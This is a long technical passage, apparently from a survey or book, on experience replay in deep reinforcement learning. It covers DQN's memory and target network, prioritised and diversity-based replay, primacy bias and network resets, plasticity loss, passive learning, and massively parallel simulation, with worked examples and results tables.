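Researchers still store unsafe examples separately. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) do so in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* to keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling. They give the same reason as Lipton and colleagues, which is that falls become rare as the robot improves, so a network trained on recent data would forget what leads to them. Their program draws a fixed share of each batch from the stored unsafe examples. An example counts for less the longer the robot stayed up after it, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is less sharp than with a fear radius.

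Ju and colleagues use the prediction to make a small correction to the robot's action before the robot carries it out, rather than only to penalise danger. The robot's policy learns with PPO, which cannot simply reuse old data, but the danger predictor can reuse it. With the complete system, the robot fell less often than with ordinary PPO under pushes, noisy actions and changes of terrain. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings, but it made the predictor harder to train and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

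A smaller memory does not preserve rare failures unless its designer selects for them. *Endpoint Replay* combines a short record of recent experience with a store of transitions that represent a much larger memory. If the larger memory held a million transitions, ten of them deaths, a representative store of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of containing any deaths.

Instead of keeping old data, an agent can be penalized for changing the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues tried this with the parking agents, but it helped little. On a scale where 0 means no net loss of earlier skills, PPO's score improved only from −0.90 to −0.76 at the best setting. A stronger penalty seemed to make new tasks harder to learn.

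*Self-ReSET* (2026) extends the idea of storing failures to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate safety model checks the reasoning as it grows and flags it after finding two unsafe points in a row. The program saves the unsafe beginnings and later trains the language model to recover from them. People don't have to label each failure by hand, but any kind of failure that the safety model misses is never stored.

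## The Atari network that needed a memory of past play

The agents that kept forgetting the edge of the hill were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which already had a replay memory. DQN's developers included one because earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often failed. They also measured how far the scores fell without it.

### Two decades of failed networks

In 1992 the program TD-Gammon learned backgammon with a network that estimated the value of each position. After a million games against itself, it played about as well as the best humans. According to *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025), a set of lecture slides, researchers spent the next twenty years trying to repeat this success in other domains, and often got bad policies or weights that grew without limit.

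In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) mention a popular explanation for why the same method did better on backgammon than on chess, Go and draughts, which have no dice. Dice rolls take even an agent with a narrow policy to many different positions. They may also make a position's value change more smoothly from one position to the next.

Lin had proposed a remedy in 1992 called *experience replay*, in which the agent stores its transitions and later trains on them again, mixed with newer ones. Lin combined this with Q-learning and a simple neural network that received only a short description of each state. Mnih and colleagues applied the idea to a network that received the last four screens of an Atari game, a total of 28,224 numbers.

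### One update, step by step

The program repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise acts at random. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
2. The program stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the memory. Once the memory holds a million, each new transition replaces the oldest.
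3. The program draws 32 transitions from the memory at random, each with the same probability.
4. For each one, it calculates a target y for the value of action a in state s.
5. It changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the batch.

The target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

or just r if the episode ended there. Here θ stands for the weights of the network in training and θ⁻ for the weights of an older copy, the *target network*. The program copies θ into θ⁻ at regular intervals, every 10,000 updates according to *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* (Tan and Brunskill, 2018). The 2013 version had no separate target network. The team added it two years later in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), because an update that raises the value of one screen often also raises the value of the next,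 and so raises the target as well.

A two-state example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the value of state A as w and that of state B as 2w. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for A is 1.98w. If w is positive, the target is higher than the estimate, so each update raises both w and the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, a program that trains only on the step from A to B increases w by 9.8% per update, or more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates.

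If the program copies the target network every 100 updates, the target stays fixed between copies, and w nearly doubles over those 100 updates. The estimates still grow without limit, but far more slowly. They shrink only if the data are more varied, with the program also training on the step out of B. That step has a target of 0, and each update on it cuts w by 40%. When the program alternates between the two steps, w falls by about a third with each pair of updates.

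Replay requires an off-policy method because older versions of the policy produced most of the stored transitions. Mnih and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Q-learning.

### What 256 neighbouring frames are worth

Replay deals with three problems that are easy to confuse. One is that neighbouring frames look alike, so each adds little new information. Each update follows the average of what the transitions in the batch call for, and the average of n independent samples with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n. If samples k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, the variance of the average is approximately

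(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The extra terms arise because every sample partly repeats the samples before and after it. The average is therefore as accurate as one taken over

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.9, 256 consecutive frames are worth about 13.

This formula assumes that all samples have the same mean and variance, that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every step, and that the run of samples is long compared with the time the correlation takes to fade. The last assumption causes little error for 256 frames, where the exact sum gives 14, but more for a batch of 32 consecutive frames, where the formula gives 1.7 and the exact sum 2.4. The other two assumptions are more doubtful in a video game, where the screen can change abruptly and the agent's play changes as it learns.

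The value of 0.9 is also only an illustration. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the weight changes from different transitions, which can be lower than the correlation between the screens. Two nearly identical screens can lead to very different weight changes if the agent scores a point on one of them.

DQN reduces the repetition a little before it stores anything, because the agent sees only every fourth frame. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9, the correlation between frames four apart is about 0.66. The 64 frames that remain out of 256 then hold about as much information as 13 independent frames, so the agent loses almost nothing by skipping the others.

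Random draws from the memory remove nearly all of the remaining correlation within a batch. Among 32 draws from a million transitions, the chance that any two lie within 50 steps of each other is about 5%, and at that distance a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps has fallen to 0.005. Shuffling makes each update less noisy because it spreads the information in the memory evenly over the batches, but it doesn't add any information. With that correlation, a million frames carry about as much information as 53,000 independent ones, whatever their order.

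### Old skills and self-made data

Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) point out in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* that Lin had already described another problem, catastrophic forgetting. Replay keeps older situations in the batches, so if an update makes the estimates for them worse, the error rises and training corrects them.

Forgetting can happen even when samples are uncorrelated, as when an agent trains on independent samples from only the first room of a game and forgets the second. Replay protects only what is still in the memory. In the 2015 experiments, the agent trained on 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, while the memory held the last million, or about 18.5 hours. The agent on the hill lost its record of rare falls this way.

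The remaining problem is that the policy determines the data, which in turn change the policy. Mnih and colleagues warn that this feedback could leave the network stuck in a poor local minimum or make its weights diverge. In their example, an agent estimates that moving left is best, so most of its new data come from the left side of the screen. If its estimates change to favour moving right, most new data come from the right side instead.

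Suppose the agent spends 95% of its time on the side it prefers, and its preference switches from left to right. If it trains only on recent play, the share of its data from the right soon jumps from 5% to 95%. With a memory of one million transitions, all collected while it preferred the left, that share is only 5.9% after 10,000 steps and reaches 50% after 500,000. This gives the agent time to find out whether the right side is better before it loses its data from the left.

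Drawing 32 independent situations from the current policy's play for each update would remove the correlation between samples. But the agent could still forget situations that this policy avoids, and its policy would still determine what it saw. Only data from other policies help with those two problems.

The memory is unusually varied when it first fills up. It covers the whole period in which the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10%, so on average more than half of the stored actions are random. After another million frames, data from an agent that acts randomly one time in ten has replaced all of it. Replay slows the narrowing of experience, but the memory can contain only what the agent has done. The full DQN still did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

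### Taking the memory away

The 2015 version of DQN played 49 games. It beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained it on five games with and without replay, and with and without the target network. Parr reproduces the rounded scores from slides by David Silver, one of DQN's developers.

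| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Adding replay to the plain method, which had neither replay nor a target network, multiplied the score by about 80 in Breakout, 29 in Enduro and roughly 3 in each of the other three games. The plain method scored 3 points in Breakout, so it knocked out at most three bricks. Replay alone did better than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. In all five games, using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. In Seaquest, for example, replay alone added 547 points and the target network alone added 727, but together they added 2,618.

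The differences are large enough that replay clearly mattered, but the exact ratios are less reliable. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. Mnih and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested the agent every 250,000 frames and reported the highest average score. That made 40 tests per learning rate, so each figure in the table is apparently the best of 120. An agent that played well briefly and then collapsed would keep its good score, so the table may understate how much replay helped with stability. Mnih and colleagues also didn't report how much the scores varied between runs.

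Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings by an informal search on five games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Those settings may have suited an agent with replay better than one without it, although trying three learning rates would have reduced the disadvantage. Replay also made a clear difference in Enduro and River Raid, which were not part of the search.

The experiment doesn't show which of the three problems replay solved, because turning replay off brings all of them back at once. Turning it off also removes the reuse of data. With replay, the program trains on each transition about 32 times, whereas an agent without a memory normally uses it only once, so some of the gain may come from more training on the same experience. The scores also don't show how the weaker agents failed, since an agent with unstable estimates could get the same low score as one that has settled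 on a trivial policy.

Perkins and colleagues tested replay on Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task. Late in training, their network without a replay memory earned about half as much reward as one whose replay favoured surprising transitions. Their results varied widely between runs, and the comparison is again hard to interpret because adding the memory changed several things at once.

A small memory would separate some of the effects. If it held only the last few thousand transitions, the program could still reuse each transition 32 times and draw batches with little correlation, but it would have almost no data from older policies. If the small memory worked as well as one holding a million transitions, forgetting and feedback probably weren't the main problems.

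### How much to keep, and for how long

A larger memory covers more varied play, but the play is also older. Researchers call the number of updates per step of play the *replay ratio*. The age of the oldest transition, counted in updates, is

memory size × replay ratio.

With a memory of one million transitions and one update per step, the oldest transition comes from a policy that is a million updates out of date. With one update every four steps, it is 250,000 updates out of date. Doubling the size of the memory therefore also doubles how out of date the oldest transition is, unless the agent also plays twice as many steps per update.

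Old transitions usually remain accurate records of how the game works, because the result of moving left on a given screen doesn't depend on which policy chose the move. Timeouts that the program recorded as deaths are an exception. However, more and more of the old transitions come from situations the agent no longer meets, and they delay its response to new ones. If the agent reaches a new level and stays there, that level makes up only a tenth of a million-transition memory after 100,000 steps. A higher replay ratio makes more use of each transition, but heavy training on a few early ones can do lasting damage.

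The grid task in which a large memory slowed learning comes from Zhang and Sutton's *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017). Handling time limits correctly removed almost all of the effect, so the result is weak evidence against large memories in general.

*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) cites this paper, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) and *Experience selection in deep reinforcement learning for control* (de Bruin and colleagues, 2018). Saxena and Scheinker conclude from these three papers that the size of the memory, the replay ratio and the rule for discarding transitions often matter as much as the rule for choosing which to replay. They credit de Bruin and colleagues with showing that which transitions the agent keeps and replays can matter as much as how many.

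Discarding transitions at random, instead of oldest first, would keep some old deaths in memory. Suppose a full memory of one million transitions contains 10,000 deaths, and the agent then plays three million steps without dying. If each new transition replaces the oldest, no deaths remain. If it replaces one chosen at random, each old transition has about a 5% chance of remaining, so around 500 deaths are left, but the memory holds fewer recent transitions.

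### Choosing what to replay

Mnih and colleagues already saw equal sampling as a limitation, since the program draws an important transition no more often than a routine one. Suppose the agent in the corridor with a prize of 100 reaches the goal once and then goes back to dying in the pit. Each death adds only one transition, so the successful walk stays in the memory for about a million more deaths, but the program draws each step of it no more often than any one of those deaths.

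Even so, the agent will probably not learn from the walk in time. The value of the prize moves back one cell each time the program happens to draw the right transition, which takes about 31,000 steps on average. Covering all fifty cells would take about 1.6 million steps, and by then the memory would have discarded the walk.

*Prioritised replay* draws a transition more often if the network's last prediction for it was badly wrong. The probability of drawing a transition is proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the error in that prediction and α sets how strongly errors count. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) tested this with DQN and found that it outperformed equal sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games.

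Prioritised replay has helped less consistently in simulated robot control, where Saxena and Scheinker report that it often does no better than equal sampling. They give two reasons. First, if a reward depends on a coin toss, the error in predicting it never goes away, so the program keeps returning to a transition from which it can learn nothing more. Second, the recorded errors go out of date, because the program recalculates an error only when it draws that transition again. In the corridor, a step that the network had predicted correctly keeps its low priority even after the value of the next cell has changed sharply.

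Other methods choose transitions for their diversity. Saxena and Scheinker mention that Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a *determinantal point process*, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. Such methods compare stored transitions with each other, which takes a lot of computation because a memory of one million transitions contains about 500 billion pairs.

Saxena and Scheinker, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, avoid the comparisons by measuring how far each transition lies from the average of the whole memory. Their measure, *statistical leverage*, ignores rewards and the network's errors. In its simplest form it works as follows:

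1. The program lists the numbers that describe each stored state, such as its coordinates, and rescales each kind of number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It picks the number with the highest excess kurtosis, which is the average of its fourth power minus 3. A high value suggests that a few transitions lie far from the rest.
3. It scores each transition by the square of that number. A typical transition scores about 1, and one that lies three standard deviations from the mean scores 9.
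4. It draws transitions with probability

p = (1 − β)/N + β × (score)/(sum of all scores),

where N is the number of stored transitions and β sets how far the program departs from equal sampling.

Prioritised replay normally shrinks the updates from transitions it draws more often, to avoid bias. Saxena and Scheinker found that with the full correction, their method trained no better than equal sampling. A transition drawn ten times as often with a tenth of the weight has the same average effect. They left out the correction and accepted that the network would train more on rare situations and less on common ones.

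They also calculated that with β = 0.5, the program draws rare transitions at most 13.5 times as often as under equal sampling, if the rare transitions differ from the common ones by five standard deviations in the chosen number and both groups are equally spread out. Making the rare transitions rarer doesn't raise this limit. On the hill, where one death per 100,000 steps meant one death in every 3,125 batches, the method could at best raise this to about one in every 230. The separate danger store that Lipton and colleagues used puts 16 dangerous states in every batch.

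The first experiment used a grid with a main room, a narrow corridor and an annex. The goal was in the main room, and the agent lost 1 point for every step. It learned from a fixed log of 40,000 transitions, only 5% of which came from the corridor and annex. The table shows how often the trained agent reached the goal from those two areas, averaged over 20 runs, and the typical error of its value estimates. "Tail sampling" is a variant that uses the scores only to find the most unusual tenth of the transitions, then draws from that tenth with equal probability.

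| Sampling method | Success from rare areas | Value error, rare areas | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88.2% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritised | 88.8% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Leverage, β = 0.5 | 94.1% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Tail sampling, β = 0.75 | 98.9% | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Half from each area, using labels | 98.7% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Tail sampling did as well as a method that used prior knowledge of which transitions were rare. With tail sampling, the error in the main room nearly tripled, but the agent still found the goal from there. The task suited tail sampling because the rare areas lay at one end of the grid, so a single coordinate was enough to identify them.

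The second experiment removed that advantage. A simulated arm with three joints had to push a disc to a goal. The path was clear in 950 recorded episodes, and in 35 the arm had to push the disc around an obstacle. No single coordinate distinguished the harder episodes, because difficulty depended on where the goal lay relative to the disc and the obstacle. With equal sampling, the agent succeeded on 49% of the harder tasks. Scoring single transitions by leverage gave 51% or 44%, depending on β, and tail sampling gave 45% or 38%, so replaying unusual transitions could make the agent worse.

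Saxena and Scheinker then scored stretches of 24 transitions by the position of the goal and its distance and direction from the disc. The share of transitions from the harder episodes in a batch rose from 6.9% to 22%, and success rose to 69%, compared with 74% for a method that used labels to draw half of each batch from those episodes. The scoring required no labels, but its designers had to know that the relation between disc and goal was what mattered.

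Both experiments used fixed logs, so the agents' choices had no effect on the data. The results show that replaying rare transitions more often can improve what an agent learns from a given set of experience. The experiments did not test whether it would help an agent whose own policy keeps narrowing that experience, as in the example of moving left.

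## Agents spoiled by their first experiences

A replay memory lets an agent train on each transition many times, but an agent that trains too heavily on the earliest ones can lose the ability to learn from later ones. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues called this the *primacy bias*, after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight. Roughly the reverse happened on the hill, where new data made the network forget old dangers.

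### A hundred transitions and a hundred thousand updates

In the most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run using SAC, which trains an *actor* network to choose actions and a *critic* network to estimate their values. SAC normally makes one update per step of play, but here it made 100,000 updates on the first 100 transitions. With batches of 256, it replayed each of those transitions 256,000 times. Training then continued as normal, but the robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions. Nikishin and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, at eleven strengths, and none helped.

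Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but the same robot also performed badly with just nine updates per step. An agent that runs badly also collects poor data, so the data could have been the cause. Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's memory to a new agent with the same settings and fresh random weights. The new agent's score rose quickly towards the best possible. The failed agent had therefore collected enough useful experience, and the damage was in its network.

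They saw the same thing in a task where an agent had to swing up a pole and earned reward only when it succeeded. One agent scored almost nothing, although about 2% of the attempts in its memory had reached the goal. Agents with a repaired network learned a nearly optimal policy under the same reward, so the first agent was stuck in a policy much worse than one it could have learned. Unlike the novice in the corridor, it had evidence that a better policy existed but couldn't use it.

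### Why early transitions count for so much

Suppose a program has a replay ratio of R updates per step, each on a batch of B transitions, and its memory keeps everything. When the memory holds n transitions, the program draws each one about RB/n times per step. Over a run of T steps, it therefore draws the transition from step t about

RB/t + RB/(t + 1) + … + RB/T ≈ RB ln(T/t)

times. With ten updates per step, batches of 256 and a million steps, it draws the transition from step 1,000 about 17,700 times and one from halfway through the run about 1,800 times. Changing the replay ratio doesn't change this imbalance, but a higher ratio means more training while the memory is still small. At ten updates per step, the network has already had 10,000 updates by the time the agent has seen 1,000 transitions.

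A network that overfits a few early transitions leads the agent to collect more like them, which can make the overfitting worse. The network may also become harder to change, so it learns little from new experiences.

Researchers call this last effect *loss of plasticity*. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by setting the network a small test during training. They add random offsets between −1 and 1 to its current outputs, train it for a fixed number of steps to produce the shifted outputs, and calculate

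plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before.

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, plasticity is 0.9, and if it falls only to 0.4, plasticity is 0.2. Other researchers look for symptoms inside the network. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists dead neurons, growing weights and *rank collapse*, in which the network's internal features become so alike that they carry less information. It adds that recent work has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards these measurable ones. But these symptoms may not be causes, and *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

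### Resetting the network and keeping the memory

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically replacing some of the network's weights with new random ones while keeping the replay memory. They reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. For an Atari agent called SPR, they reset only the last of five layers, because resetting the whole network noticeably lowered its scores. They suspect that the earlier layers hold much of what the agent has learned about the images.

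The table shows SAC's average score on ten simulated control tasks, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. The maximum possible score is 1,000.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At 256 updates per step, resets raised the score thirteenfold, but mostly because the agent without them had collapsed. Comparing the best score in each column is fairer and gives a gain of about 30%. At one update per step, resets seemed to lower the score, although the margins of error overlap.

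On 26 Atari games, resets raised SPR's score by the same kind of average from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human level. The ordinary mean rose more, from 0.58 to 0.90, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down. In Pong, the agent did worse with resets.

The reset works only if the agent keeps its replay memory. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the memory as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the memory intact, it often returned to its previous score within a few thousand steps.

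They also reset an agent's layers to the weights they had at the start of training, and this worked almost as well as using new random weights. Unlucky initial weights therefore can't explain the failures. A more likely explanation is the data the network trains on first. At the start of training it has only a few similar transitions, but after a reset at step 200,000 it has 200,000, collected by many versions of the policy.

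But resets don't remove the imbalance in replay. Between a reset at step 200,000 and the next at step 400,000, the formula gives about 0.69RB draws for each transition already in memory and 0.29RB for one collected at step 300,000. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) concludes from a small experiment on two tasks that resets alone are not enough, and its method makes older transitions less likely to be drawn. That could be risky in a task like the hill, where the old transitions include the rare falls the agent needs to remember.

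Each reset also makes performance drop sharply, which matters if the agent is controlling a real robot. *AltNet* describes an earlier method that reduces this problem by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) argues that relearning everything wastes computation, and notes that researchers don't fully understand why resets work.

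### Learning from another agent's play

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found that a successful agent's data is often no more useful to a new agent than a failed agent's data. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games. The two networks started with different random weights but learned from the same batches in the same order. The *active* agent played to collect the data, and the *passive* agent played only in tests. The researchers called this *tandem* learning, after the two-person bicycle where only the front rider steers.

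The passive agent generally did far worse than the active agent, although both learned from the same data. For example, suppose moving left in some state is worth 10 and moving right is worth 8, but the passive network estimates 12 for moving right. If the passive agent were playing, it would move right, get less than estimated and correct the estimate. But the active agent nearly always moves left, so the data contain few examples of moving right that could correct the mistake, and the passive agent moves right when tested. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

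Overestimates can spread from state to state through bootstrapping. To test whether this caused the passive network's poor performance, Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active network's targets instead. Its overestimates disappeared, but it still did much worse in all but the easiest games. Making the active agent act at random more often narrowed the gap. Making the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action had little effect, probably because this added no new kinds of action to the data. To help a passive learner, varied data needs to include actions that the active agent would normally avoid.

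The same problem appeared even when the two agents started out identical. The researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original's weights and trained the copy on the original's continued play. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse, even though its data came from the same policy it had started with.

Training the passive agent on some of its own experience helped most. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

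This also explains why the new agent in the primacy-bias test did so well. It inherited another agent's memory but then collected its own experience and could correct its mistakes. If the inherited memory held a million transitions, the new agent's own transitions would make up 10% of the total after about 111,000 steps and 20% after 250,000. The failed agent's data were therefore good enough to start from, but the test doesn't show that an agent could have learned the task from them alone.

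The two experiments also differed in their algorithms, their tasks and when the learner received the data. The new agent had the whole memory from the start, whereas the passive agent received data in the order its partner had learned from them. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes a way to test whether this timing matters, using one passive learner that draws on the complete memory from the beginning and another that trains on the original sequence of batches.

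### Overfitting or runaway values

Li and colleagues found that high error on held-out transitions best explained poor learning from limited data. They also trained agents to make a simulated fish swim, using the recorded experience of a successful agent that had used resets. These agents still did worse as the number of updates per step increased, so poor data collection could not be the whole explanation. Shuffling the recording, so that the kind of data no longer changed during training, didn't solve the problem either.

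The error on held-out transitions rose with the number of updates. To test how useful this error is as a warning, Li and colleagues used it to choose among four replay ratios and ranked the chosen agent from 1 (best) to 4. Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5. On the fish task, choosing by held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, while the other three measures gave between 2.2 and 2.4. Over seven tasks its advantage was much smaller, with an average rank of 1.61 against 1.70 to 1.82 for the other measures.

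They caution that high held-out error doesn't prove overfitting, because the critic's targets keep changing as it learns. Their agents were also passive, and Ostrovski and colleagues had found that extra updates make passive learners worse. A lack of corrective experience may therefore explain part of the decline.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, dispute the overfitting explanation more directly. They repeated the heavy early training on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, using 1,000 random transitions and up to 100,000 updates. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so discounted returns cannot exceed 100, but the critic's estimates became enormous, even for the transitions it was training on. An overfitted critic would have been accurate on those transitions. The agents could still learn afterwards,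 but took much longer.

Hussing and colleagues think the growth begins when the actor chooses an action that is missing from the data and the critic overestimates its value. That estimate becomes part of the next target, so the critic raises its other estimates too. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, then builds up momentum and keeps pushing them in the same direction. When the researchers made the actor stay close to the recorded actions, the estimates still grew, but much less. The early training phase has the same weakness as tandem learning, because the agent makes thousands of updates without trying any of the actions it has come to favour.

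Their remedy limits how the network can produce large values. The critic's last layer calculates Q = w · f, where f is a list of features from the earlier layers and w is a list of weights. Dividing f by its length gives it a length of 1, so

|Q| ≤ ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The critic can now produce a large estimate only by increasing the last layer's weights, not by inflating the features. With this change, the agent began learning immediately after the 100,000 early updates. On a set of 15 tasks, it did about as well on average with eight updates per step and no resets as a standard agent did with 32 updates and resets.

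Normalisation was especially useful for simulated dogs, which are very hard to control. Agents that used resets without it did no better than a random policy, because they never collected anything useful for the new network to learn from. With normalisation, the agent did well at just one update per step. Adding resets to the normalised network improved its average score further at 32 updates per step, so runaway values were not the only problem.

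Li and colleagues' agents already used a similar normalisation, and they still got worse on the fish task as the number of updates rose. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) suggests how bad targets could produce what looks like overfitting. In one experiment, a second critic learned from the main critic's targets but did not influence the agent's behaviour. When the main critic was small, the second had higher held-out error regardless of its own size. High held-out error can therefore come from targets that generalise badly, even if the network has enough capacity and the data are good.

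### Newer networks and noisier tasks

Several newer designs work at high replay ratios without resets. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents SimbaV2, a network that kept improving as updates per step increased. Without resets, its predecessor stopped improving at two updates per step on one set of hard tasks. Resets slightly lowered SimbaV2's scores because the network lost time relearning. A version with the other changes but without the normalisation failed at high ratios, so the normalisation seems essential. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes another normalised method that works reliably at up to five updates per step without resets.

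These results suggest that a well-designed network may not need resets, at least in the simulated tasks researchers use to test them. Resets can still be useful when there is noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated robots and added random errors to the agent's observations or actions. They reasoned that such errors should average out if every transition counts equally, but could mislead an agent that relies too heavily on its early experience. They therefore expected resets to help more as the noise increased. This happened with noisy observations but not with noisy actions.

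The link between plasticity and performance also depended on the task. On the four-legged robot, most agents that failed completely had lost nearly all their plasticity. On a walking humanoid, many agents failed after only a mild loss. On an easier two-legged runner, agents with more plasticity scored slightly lower. Plasticity loss was worst early in training, which fits the primacy-bias explanation, but in the four-legged robot's noisiest setting the critic's estimates also diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy tasks, keeping values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data. Resets kept values stable and preserved plasticity under observation noise, but adding a common form of normalisation to them made the results worse.

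*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) also treats runaway values as the more serious failure. It tracks both warning signs in SAC at up to 16 updates per step, in large networks with no normalisation. Hussing and colleagues, however, saw agents recover from inflated values, though slowly. Some of their agents remained stuck after the values fell and the features collapsed. Recovery may therefore depend on the task, the network and how far the values have risen.

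Some researchers now look for primacy bias in language models, whose first experiences come from *pre-training*, the initial training on large amounts of text. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes that a model may learn poor representations of things that are rare in its pre-training data and then explore them too little during reinforcement learning. It studies the idea in a small image-classification task where the researchers control how rare each class is. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) applies resets to language models that train repeatedly on the same data. It reports fewer inactive neurons than with standard training, and better results on later tests.

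## Thousands of simulated copies that all restart together

Running many copies of the task at once can also vary an agent's training data, without the storage a replay memory needs or its restriction to off-policy methods. If some copies are near the start of an episode while others are near the end, even a few steps from each give a batch with many different situations. But if every copy starts at the same moment, they all reach each stage together, and even a batch from thousands of copies can consist almost entirely of similar situations.

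### Sixteen players and no memory

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) replaced DQN's replay memory with up to 16 players on one computer, each with its own copy of an Atari game. Each player took a few steps, calculated a change to the weights of the network they all shared, and applied it without waiting for the others. In the Q-learning versions, the players took random actions at different rates, which made them less likely to be in similar situations.

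Their best method was asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, an on-policy method whose critic estimates the value V of each state. When a player has moved from state s₀ to s_k in k steps, the program compares what it earned with what the critic expected:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s_k) − V(s₀)

If A is positive, the program makes the action taken in s₀ more likely, and if A is negative, less likely.

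After four days of training without a graphics processor, A3C averaged 497% of human performance over 57 games, compared with 122% for DQN after eight days with one. A few very high scores can inflate an average. A3C's median score was 117%, slightly below the 128% of a DQN with prioritised replay.

One-step Q-learning reached a set score 24 times as fast with 16 players as with one. Sixteen times the computing power can't explain all of that speedup, and Mnih and colleagues found that the method often needed less data when more players contributed. They added that a memory could still be useful, because it lets a program reuse experience that is hard to collect.

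*Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives two reasons for using several actors: they make the data less correlated and weaken the feedback between the policy and its data. The second benefit is limited if all the actors follow the same policy. If that policy usually moves to the left side of the screen, most of the actors will be there.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) later removed both the replay memory and the target network from Q-learning. Its method, PQN, trains on fresh transitions from many copies, so its batches contain only what the current policy does. It keeps the network stable by normalising the signals inside it. PQN reached human level on 40 of 57 Atari games and fell short mainly in games where exploration is hard.

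When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a memory of one million transitions, it reached the same final score but took about six times as long to train. In those games, old data added little once the batches were varied and the network was normalised. This suggests that DQN's memory may have helped more by mixing its batches than by preserving old skills, though PQN differs from DQN in other ways.

### A batch from a single moment

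GPU simulators can now run thousands of copies of an environment at once. With N copies and K steps from each, a batch holds N × K transitions. Designers often keep K small to update the policy frequently. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) showed in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* what can go wrong when K is much smaller than the length of an episode.

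Their toy task is a chain of 40 blocks, each lasting 5 steps, so an episode lasts 200 steps. Each block has one correct action out of 20, which earns 0.5, and any other action loses 0.5. The program runs 512 copies and updates the policy with PPO after every 5 steps. In the simplest version, a copy moves on to the next block whichever action it takes.

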